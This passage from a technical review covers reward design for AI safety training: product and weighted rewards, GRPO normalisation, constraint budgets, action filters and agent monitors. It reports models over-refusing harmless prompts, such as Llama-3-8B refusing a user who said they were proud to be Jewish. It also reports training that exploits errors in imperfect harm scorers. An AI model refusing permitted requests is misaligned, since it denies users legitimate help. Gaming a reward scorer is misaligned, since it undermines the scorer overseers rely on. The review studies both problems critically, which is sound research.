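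OpenAI's earlier safety training taught models either to comply or to refuse, depending on the apparent intent of the prompt. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that replaced it in GPT-5. It rewards the answer with

$$r=h\cdot s.$$

This is SCPO's formula with $k=1$ and a graded safety score in place of a probability. Both factors lie between 0 and 1, which avoids the problems with negative rewards. A response with a severe violation has $s=0$ and gets zero reward, however helpful it is.

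An answer can score as helpful by doing what the user asked, or by serving the user's underlying needs through safe alternatives and a well-explained refusal. The second kind of help is important because a bare refusal scores close to zero when the reward is a product. In the example, a bare refusal scores 0.05, less than the full instructions at 0.10. A refusal with useful alternatives and a helpfulness of 0.5 would score 0.49.

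The table shows the results of all three rules for the example. The weighted difference uses $1-s$ as the cost. For the switch, the table gives values before the logit is applied, since the logit does not change their order.

| Rule | Full instructions | Bare refusal | Partial safe answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference, $\lambda=0.2$ | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.58 | Full instructions |
| Difference, $\lambda=1$ | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.50 | Partial answer |
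| Difference, $\lambda=10$ | −8.05 | −0.15 | −0.40 | Refusal |
| Switch, tagged prompt | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.90 | Refusal |
| Switch, untagged prompt | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 | Partial answer |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.54 | Partial answer |

Under the weighted difference, the partial answer scores highest for any $\lambda$ between about 0.44 and 6.9. Above about 6.9, the refusal scores highest because its harm score is 0.08 lower.

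Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores requires no weight, but the safety scorer's scale has a similar effect. If the scorer treated the full instructions as a mild violation and gave them a safety score of 0.7, their combined score would be 0.67, higher than the partial answer's.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. On 2,000 prompts related to illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. The reviewers found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two were about equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored roughly 0.5 higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. It did slightly worse on openly malicious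 requests for illicit help, although Yuan and colleagues think those extra failures were probably less severe.

These results support the training method as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of multiplying the two scores. The safe-completion model also learned from different example answers before reinforcement learning, and the experiment did not compare the product with a weighted difference of the scores.

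### Normalising scores within a group

Many developers now train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs no value network. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers. It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. With separate helpfulness and harm scores, the developer has to decide whether to add them before or after this normalization.

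Suppose helpfulness now runs from 0 to 10 while safety still runs from 0 to 1. The group also includes a fourth answer, which gives a brief general overview.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Advantage, scores added first | Advantage, each score standardised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 9.5 | 0.10 | 1.13 | −0.30 |
| Bare refusal | 0.5 | 0.98 | −1.24 | −0.60 |
| Partial safe answer | 6.0 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
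| Brief overview | 4.0 | 0.94 | −0.23 | 0.23 |

If the scores are added before they are standardised, the ranking follows helpfulness, because the spread of helpfulness scores in this group is about nine times that of the harm scores. Standardising each score first gives the two equal weight, and the partial answer then ranks highest.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* gives the general formula. If the scores are added first, a cost with weight $\lambda_k$ has an effective weight of

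$$\tilde\lambda_k=\lambda_k\,\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_S},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the spread of that cost in the group and $\sigma_S$ is the spread of the combined score. Since $\sigma_S$ depends on every weight, raising the weight on one constraint also changes the influence of the others. Standardising each score first keeps the weights as set.

Adding the reward and the weighted penalty before normalizing can cancel the safety weight $\lambda$. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) considers harmful prompts where the reward depends only on the probability of harm $p$. With the penalty, the reward is $1-(1+\lambda)p$. The factor $1+\lambda$ multiplies both the differences between answers and their standard deviation, so it drops out of the advantage. Two answers with harm probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 have advantages of 0.71 and −0.71 whether $\lambda$ is 0 or 9. In Han's experiment, the weight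 rose above 3 in this setting, yet harmful answers were no less common than without a budget (10.2% with it, 8.9% without).

Adding rewards together before standardising them can also lose information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one answer fails both, the other gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one or both. Standardising each reward before adding them gives 0.71 for one pass and 1.41 for two. The GDPO method does this, then rescales the totals across the whole batch. It did better than adding first in tool use, mathematics and coding, but none of these experiments involved harm.

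Another option is to leave out the division by the standard deviation. The safety weight then keeps its full effect, but so does any difference in units between the scores. Liu and colleagues found that leaving out the division did not improve results in their tool-use task.

A drawback of standardising each score is that it enlarges trivial differences. Suppose four answers to a harmless question have safety scores of 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99. After standardising, the lowest becomes −1.22 and the highest 1.22, almost as far from zero as the burglary instructions' safety score of −1.50 in the table. A meaningless difference of 0.02 could then outweigh a real difference in helpfulness. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues more generally that standardising still weights the rewards implicitly, and that conflicting goals still interfere with each other in the update.

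Weights may also fail when one goal is much easier than the other. Liu and colleagues found that a model often improves the easier score first, whatever the weights. They recommend counting the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold. For the alarm question, a developer could count helpfulness only if safety is at least 0.8. Adding the two scores from the first table would then give 0.10 for the full instructions, 1.03 for the refusal and 1.50 for the partial answer.

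### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. A model can reach a high safety score this way, since an empty answer contains nothing harmful.

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 openly available models refused harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to toxic ones. The table gives four of their results on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that includes many harmless requests that look dangerous.

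| Model | Toxic prompts with an unsafe answer | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Across all 21 models, the refusal rate and the rate of unsafe answers had almost no correlation (−0.03), so frequent refusals are not evidence of safety. Both rates were low for the Qwen model. However, the models differ in much more than their safety weight, so raising that weight for a single model could still involve a trade-off between the two rates. The rates of unsafe answers also varied considerably with the choice of judge, while the refusal rates were stable.

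Over-refusal can be limited to certain subjects. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who said only that they were proud to be Jewish, apparently because the message named a religious group.

Rewarding only safety can make a model less helpful. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) used a judge's probability of safety as the reward in GRPO. Successful attacks on a Llama model became much rarer, but all 15 saved versions did worse than the original model in a test of general helpfulness. When the reward also included helpfulness on ordinary prompts, the Llama model won 59% and 53% of comparisons in two runs. A Qwen model improved less and remained less helpful than it was before training.

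In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) also choose the reward by type of prompt. Responses to harmless prompts earn a helpfulness score, which keeps the model from learning to refuse everything. On harmful prompts, the final answer earns a safety score, and the reasoning before it earns a small reward for exploring harmful readings of the request. The idea is that a model that has considered harmful readings can better tell when a request is innocent.

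Adding the two rewards and applying the total to the whole text made the reasoning steadily more harmful and answers to harmless prompts less helpful. Training was stable once each reward applied only to the part of the text it scored. The resulting model had the best balance between safety and refusals among open models of its size.

### Separate budgets for harm and refusal

Instead of choosing weights, Han sets a budget of 10% for harmful answers to harmful prompts and another 10% for refusals of harmless ones. The reward for an answer is

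$$r=\begin{cases}1-p_h-\lambda_h\,\tilde p_h & \text{for a harmful prompt,}\\ 0.65\,p_f+0.35\,(1-p_r)-\lambda_r\,\tilde p_r & \text{for a harmless prompt.}\end{cases}$$

Here $p_h$ is a scorer's probability that the answer gives harmful help, $p_r$ that it refuses, and $p_f$ that it is useful. A tilde marks a corrected probability, and each $\lambda$ rises while the average of its corresponding corrected probability is over budget.

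The correction is necessary because a scorer can rank answers well and still get the average wrong. If it overstates a rate by $b$, the weight pushes the true rate towards the budget minus $b$. Han's scorer, a small open model, gave an average refusal probability of 0.18 on harmless prompts when the true rate was 0.02. With a bias of 0.16 and a budget of 0.10, the target refusal rate was −0.06, which no model can reach, so the weight kept rising and penalised refusals that were already rare. If the scorer had understated the rate by a large amount instead, the constraint would have had no effect.

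Han corrected the probabilities with a rising step function fitted to about 200 labelled answers per question. The step function would give many different answers the same score, so the first part of the reward uses the raw probability, which still distinguishes between them.

The model trained in the experiment has 2 billion parameters and takes images and text as input. The table gives averages over three runs. Both versions with budgets standardise each score before weighting it.

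| Training | Harmful answers, 1,037 attack prompts | Refusals, 100 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no budgets | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Budgets, raw probabilities | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Budgets, corrected probabilities | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The correction accounts for most of the gain. Refusals rose by about three prompts in 100, too few to establish a difference, and over-refusal was at most 2% on a larger set of 400 prompts. Without the division by the standard deviation, 6.1% of answers were harmful, and the model changed less than half as much from the original.

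The same judge labelled the answers for the correction and scored the final test, which might favour the corrected version. When a different judge labelled the answers, the version without division had 6.6% harmful answers instead of 6.1%, so this effect seems small.

A model's harm rate on new prompts can differ from the budget set on training prompts. With budgets of 20%, 10% and 5%, the harm rates on unseen attacks were 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%.

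### Over-optimising the harm score

A learned score only approximates human judgement. Bista describes a finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that training against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower quality, as measured by a better reward model, even while the imperfect model's score keeps rising. The same happens without training when a program samples many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

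Training with a harm score leaves the unsafe answers that the scorer misses. Suppose a model gives 100 unsafe answers in 1,000, and the scorer catches 55% of them, as Meta's did at its threshold. If training removes exactly those 55, the scorer flags none of the 45 that remain. If those 45 also have high helpfulness scores, training makes such answers more common.

A common safeguard penalizes the model for moving away from the original model. Llama 2's full reward subtracts $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from the original's and $\beta$ is 0.01 or 0.005. The penalty limits how much the model can exploit the scorer's errors, but it also limits legitimate improvement.

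Developers can also retrain the scorer on the model's latest answers. Meta did this throughout development, and also compared the scorer's results with those of a more general reward model and found no divergence. Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each round, but its accuracy at telling safe from unsafe answers still fell from 96% in the first round to about 85% in the next two. Bista recommends testing the final model with human judgements and adversarial prompts not used in training.

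### Agents that act over many steps

Forecasting harm matters again when a language model uses tools. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* that a single wrong step, such as entering a password, can do irreversible harm. A harm score for the finished run comes after the damage and does not identify the step that caused it. Their method makes the agent check each plan before it acts or refuses, but the reward still comes from a judge that compares whole runs.

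Researchers have begun to train critics for such agents, so far mainly to predict success. The critic in *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) tracked future returns better than PPO's on five benchmarks, while using about as many training resources as GRPO. Performance fell when the critic learned from its own prediction one step ahead instead of several steps at once. A harm critic for long runs might also need to learn from several steps at once, since its labels tend to come late too.

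Other work forecasts harm but does not use the forecast as a reward. *JANUS* (2026) trains a monitor that first predicts a summary of how the run will continue and then judges whether it is safe. The forecast has to extend far enough ahead to catch later violations. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that agents still committed violations later in a run even when predictions about individual actions were correct.

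Training on helpfulness and safety one after the other avoids the need to combine them into one reward. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) scored tool-using agents separately on helpfulness and safety. After safety training, further training on helpfulness alone left 84% of the safety gains in place.

Combined rewards have produced only partial gains for agents so far. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) used constrained GRPO, with a safety weight of at most 6, to train a 7-billion-parameter model to act as a general practitioner in simulated consultations. The model diagnosed more accurately than one trained with plain GRPO and missed fewer patients who needed a referral, but it still missed 82.1% of them.

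## When a separate constraint or an action filter serves better

A designer can use a safety critic to constrain policy updates or filter actions instead of shaping the reward. A constraint is suitable when the task allows a limited amount of unsafe behavior, because a fixed safety weight often fails in that case. If every violation is unacceptable, a filter is the better fit.

### Constrained policy updates

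CPO, the 2017 method of Achiam and colleagues, looks for the best policy that is both close to the current one and within the budget. Let $A_r$ and $A_c$ be an action's advantages, meaning how much more reward or cost it brings than the current policy's average. From policy $\pi_k$, the update solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[A_r(s,a)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[A_c(s,a)]}{1-\gamma}\le d,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

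The states come from the current policy's runs and the actions from the new policy. The last condition limits how much the action probabilities can change. In the route example, this rule can find the half-and-half policy. An agent that takes the shortcut 40% of the time has an expected cost of 0.04, and the updates make it take the shortcut more often until the expected cost reaches 0.05.

CPO recalculates the weight on cost at every update. Achiam and colleagues compared this with a weight that adapts gradually. Once a four-legged robot had learned to run, after about 350 updates, the adaptive weight rose too slowly to stop cost from going far over the limit. Starting the weight at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limit but could greatly reduce its return. However, CPO's updates rely on estimates, and CPO far exceeded the cost limit in Zhang and Guo's navigation tasks.

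If no nearby policy is within the budget, CPO takes a recovery step that only reduces cost, without regard to reward. With a budget of zero, these steps can dominate training. *SB-TRPO* illustrates this with a task much like the earlier room example. Staying out of the room is the quickest way to reduce cost, so CPO never makes entering more likely. An agent that enters 30% of the time at the start can never get more than 30% of the best safe return.

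*SB-TRPO* requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available nearby. Suppose the average cost is 20 and the safest nearby policy has a cost of 16. At the paper's setting of 0.75, the update must bring the cost down to 17, which leaves room to improve the reward. In practice, the algorithm mixes a reward step with a cost step. If the reward step would raise cost by 1 and the cost step would cut it by 4, a mix of 20% reward step and 80% cost step gives the required cut of 3.

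The experiments compared this method with ten others on seven tasks, all with a budget of zero. The table gives results for PointGoal2, where a simple robot drives to goals among many hazards.

| Method | Episodes without a violation | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 2.4 | 18 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.5 | 9.3 |
| RCPO, adaptive penalty | 85% | 0.0 | 12 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, adaptive penalty | 47% | 2.8 | 42 |

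SB-TRPO earns a useful reward with fewer violations than PPO-Lagrangian, but about a third of its episodes still include one. It does better in the circling and speed-limit tasks, where at least 98% of episodes have no violations. The paper recommends adding safeguards at run time. It also notes that when the budget is zero, an adaptive weight can never decrease, because cost can never fall below the budget.

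### Rejecting or correcting actions

SQRL, the method of Srinivasan and colleagues, samples several actions from the policy and discards any whose predicted chance of failure is above a threshold. It chooses among the rest according to the policy's probabilities. If none remain, it takes the sampled action with the lowest predicted chance of failure.

In a simulated navigation task, an agent with a threshold of 0.05 walked around two lava pits, while one with a threshold of 0.2 took the narrow bridge between them. SQRL's filter also reduced failures while agents learned new tasks. A four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time, a third as often as with plain SAC. In a task where a robotic hand turns a cube, SQRL dropped the cube least often, but its final performance was lower than SAC's because it acted more cautiously.

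The threshold applies to each action, so it cannot enforce a positive budget on average cost. In the route example, any threshold below 0.1 rules out the shortcut, and any higher threshold always allows it. SQRL's safety guarantee also assumes an exact critic, training data that cover every situation the agent will meet, and a safe action in every safe state.

Another kind of filter replaces a rejected action with one from a separate safety policy. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) train that policy on a reward that rises with distance from the unsafe region. Entering the region at step $t$ brings a penalty of $1/(\gamma^t(1-\gamma))$, which grows over the episode to offset discounting. With exact values, a state's value is positive if the agent can still stay safe and negative if it cannot. Learned values are less reliable, so Sue and colleagues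 add a margin by raising the filter's threshold above zero.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* corrects the action instead of replacing it. Its critics predict whether a robot will stay upright for the next $H$ steps. If $a$ is the proposed action and $g$ is the gradient of predicted safety with respect to it, the corrected action is

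$$a^*=a+\frac{\max(0,\,m-g^\top a)}{\lVert g\rVert^2+\sigma^2/\kappa}\,g.$$

Here $m$ is the level that $g^\top a$ must reach, $\sigma$ is the disagreement among the critics, and $\kappa$ is a constant. For a single motor with $g=2$ and a shortfall of 0.4, the correction is 0.2 when the critics agree and 0.1 when $\sigma^2/\kappa=4$. The filter therefore corrects the action less where the critics disagree, although the safety estimate gives more weight to the most pessimistic critics.

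In simulation, a four-legged robot trained on flat ground with this filter coped better with noise, pushes and uneven terrain than one trained with plain PPO or with a filter that constrains only the next step. The filter worked better when it looked 25 steps (half a second) ahead than 50, because the longer forecast was harder to learn and made the filter too cautious.

### Different proposals with the same result

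A filter can hide the consequences of a bad proposal from the agent. Suppose a robot near a person is allowed to drive at up to 2 metres per second, and the best speed is 1. The filter reduces any proposal above 2 to 2, so an agent that proposes 5 would earn the same reward by proposing 4, and it may never discover that 1 is better.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They compare two ways of training with a filter that replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. The first treats the filter as part of the environment. A perfect value function then gives the same value to all proposed actions that lead to the same executed action, though errors in a learned one may still produce some gradient between them. The second treats the filter as the last layer of the policy and computes gradients through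 it. The gradient is then exactly zero in the direction of the correction, regardless of how accurate the value function is.

With TD3, which has a deterministic policy, the second approach did clearly worse in three of four tasks, and some runs never converged. With A2C, which has a stochastic policy and a value function that takes only the state as input, the two approaches produce identical updates.

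The usual remedy is to penalise the squared size of the correction, which is a form of reward shaping. With a weight of 1, proposing 5 metres per second loses 9 points and proposing 3 loses 1, so the agent again has a reason to slow down. For a deterministic policy, this penalty does not change the best behaviour, because the agent can propose the corrected action and lose nothing. A policy with random noise keeps losing points near the boundary. This may explain why the penalty slightly reduced A2C's return in a navigation task where the best path runs close to obstacles.

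When the filter is part of the policy, a reward penalty cannot restore the missing gradient. Earlier work added the size of the current correction to the policy's loss, which moves proposals only as far as the boundary of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues instead train a penalty critic to predict the discounted sum of future corrections. They use its gradient with respect to the original proposal, which can move proposals well inside the safe set.

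Both remedies improved TD3 in all four tasks. The penalty critic did better in the three tasks where safety and performance mostly agree, such as balancing a drone, and the simpler loss did better in navigation. In every task, at least one remedy matched or beat the approach that treats the filter as part of the environment and penalises corrections. However, computing gradients through the filter took 3 to 12 times as long.

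### The argument for separating safety from reward

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that penalties, adaptive weights and methods that alternate between reward and cost share a flaw, because they all update the same policy both to raise reward and to reduce harm. When those goals require different actions, one part of the update can undo the other.

Some cancellation is unavoidable, since the gradients of the task reward and the cost penalty balance exactly at the best policy for a penalised reward. A more serious problem is that they can also balance at a poor policy, such as one that never enters the room.

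FAITH divides the work between separate networks. Its critic predicts the worst harm that will occur if the agent acts as safely as possible from the next step on:

$$Q_h(s,a)=\max\Big\{h(s),\;\min_{a'}Q_h(s',a')\Big\},$$

where $h$ is positive in unsafe states and larger for worse violations. A filter network then learns to turn a proposed action $a$ into an executed action $\tilde a$ by minimising

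$$\lVert\tilde a-a\rVert^2+\lambda\max\big(0,\;Q_h(s,\tilde a)+\delta\big),$$

with $\delta$ as a safety margin. If no action is safe, the same loss favours the least harmful one. The task policy learns with the filter in place, and its reward contains no term for the safety constraint. With a perfect filter and no randomness in the environment, the best policy of this kind earns as much as the best policy that never violates the constraint.

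The largest test used a simulated humanoid robot that had to keep its whole body out of a protected area. The comparison filter adjusts only the robot's walking direction and speed, and works with a policy trained without the filter.

| Method | Walking: safe runs | Walking: return | After a push: safe runs | After a push: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
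| Simple filter, strictest setting | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Simple filter, looser setting | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

The results strongly support using a filter, but FAITH's advantage over the simple filter is small. After a push, its share of safe runs is less than one percentage point higher, which is just over one standard error for 4,096 runs. Its return is lower after a push because the robot lets itself fall away from the protected area instead of keeping its balance.

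The humanoid tests do not include a penalty method, so the evidence against penalties comes from two small tasks. In one, a robot drives in circles, and FAITH was the only method with no violations. In the other, an agent controls a point on a line, and a large penalty kept harm as low as FAITH did when a violation was unavoidable.

FAITH still has a safety weight, the $\lambda$ in the filter's loss. Cutting its maximum to a quarter reduced the share of safe runs on the line from 100% to 0.01%. Doubling the maximum kept every run safe and lowered the return only slightly. A designer can therefore set this weight high with less risk than a weight in the task reward, which can stop the agent from learning the task if it is too large.

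### What shaping still offers

Shaping changes only the reward, so it works with any reinforcement learning algorithm, whereas CPO and SB-TRPO need their own update rules. The trained policy also runs without a critic or a filter. A policy trained behind a filter may depend on it. For example, the robot that keeps proposing 5 metres per second will drive at that speed if the filter fails. SQRL and the receding-horizon method reduce this dependence by also training the policy to propose actions that the filter would accept.

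Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, combine training for safety with a filter. They add a safety term, multiplied by a fixed weight, to the value of each action during training. For a few discrete actions, and without a small constant that prevents division by zero, the term is

$$-\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,Q_c(s,a)}{V_c(s)},$$

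which is the action's share of the expected future cost. Suppose a car brakes 80% of the time, with an expected cost of 0.1, and swerves otherwise, with a cost of 1.6. The terms are −0.2 for braking and −0.8 for swerving. If the car swerves only 1% of the time, they become −0.86 and −0.14, which favours the more dangerous action. With these costs held fixed, the term alone would leave the car swerving about 6% of the time, so it needs support from another safety mechanism.

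The filter provides some of that support. When the robot is near a hazard, a learned model predicts the results of several sampled actions, and the filter rejects those that would bring the robot too close. The required margin depends on the model's recent errors, and the model adapts to changes in properties such as friction and mass. The filter usually looks only one or two steps ahead, so it would act too late in the braking example, and the robot has to learn during training to anticipate hazards earlier.

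In eight combinations of robot and task, with three training runs each, the safety term and the filter each reduced violations. Together they gave the best balance of return and safety, including under physical conditions outside the training range. Episodes took 5% to 45% longer to run with the combined method.

### Choosing a method

| Conditions | Method favoured | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Positive budget, violations acceptable during training | CPO or an adaptive weight on observed cost | Both work towards the budget itself. If a deterministic policy keeps switching sides of the budget, mix policies at random. |
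| Positive budget, reliable critic, hazards the agent can steer around | Shaping with a forecast and an adaptive weight | Early warning helps most here, but the designer must check how often the reward counts each violation. |
| Budget near zero, training in simulation, no filter possible at run time | SB-TRPO, or a large failure penalty if the environment has little randomness | SB-TRPO can improve the reward while it reduces cost. Neither ensures zero violations in practice. |
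| Budget near zero, reliable critic, filter possible at run time | FAITH or a similar filter, with the policy trained behind it | The filter can block a bad action before it causes harm. |
| Few violations acceptable while learning a new task | SQRL, with a critic trained beforehand where failures are tolerable | The filter protects the agent from the start of the new task. |
| Unreliable critic | A constraint on observed cost, plus a run-time check based on measured distances or a tested model | Errors in the critic would distort a shaped reward and mislead a filter that relies on it. |
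| Only the reward can be changed, or the policy must run alone | Shaping | It needs no special update rule and no extra software at run time. |
| Physical conditions likely to change after training | Training for safety plus an adaptive filter | Training supplies foresight, and the filter adjusts to the new conditions. |
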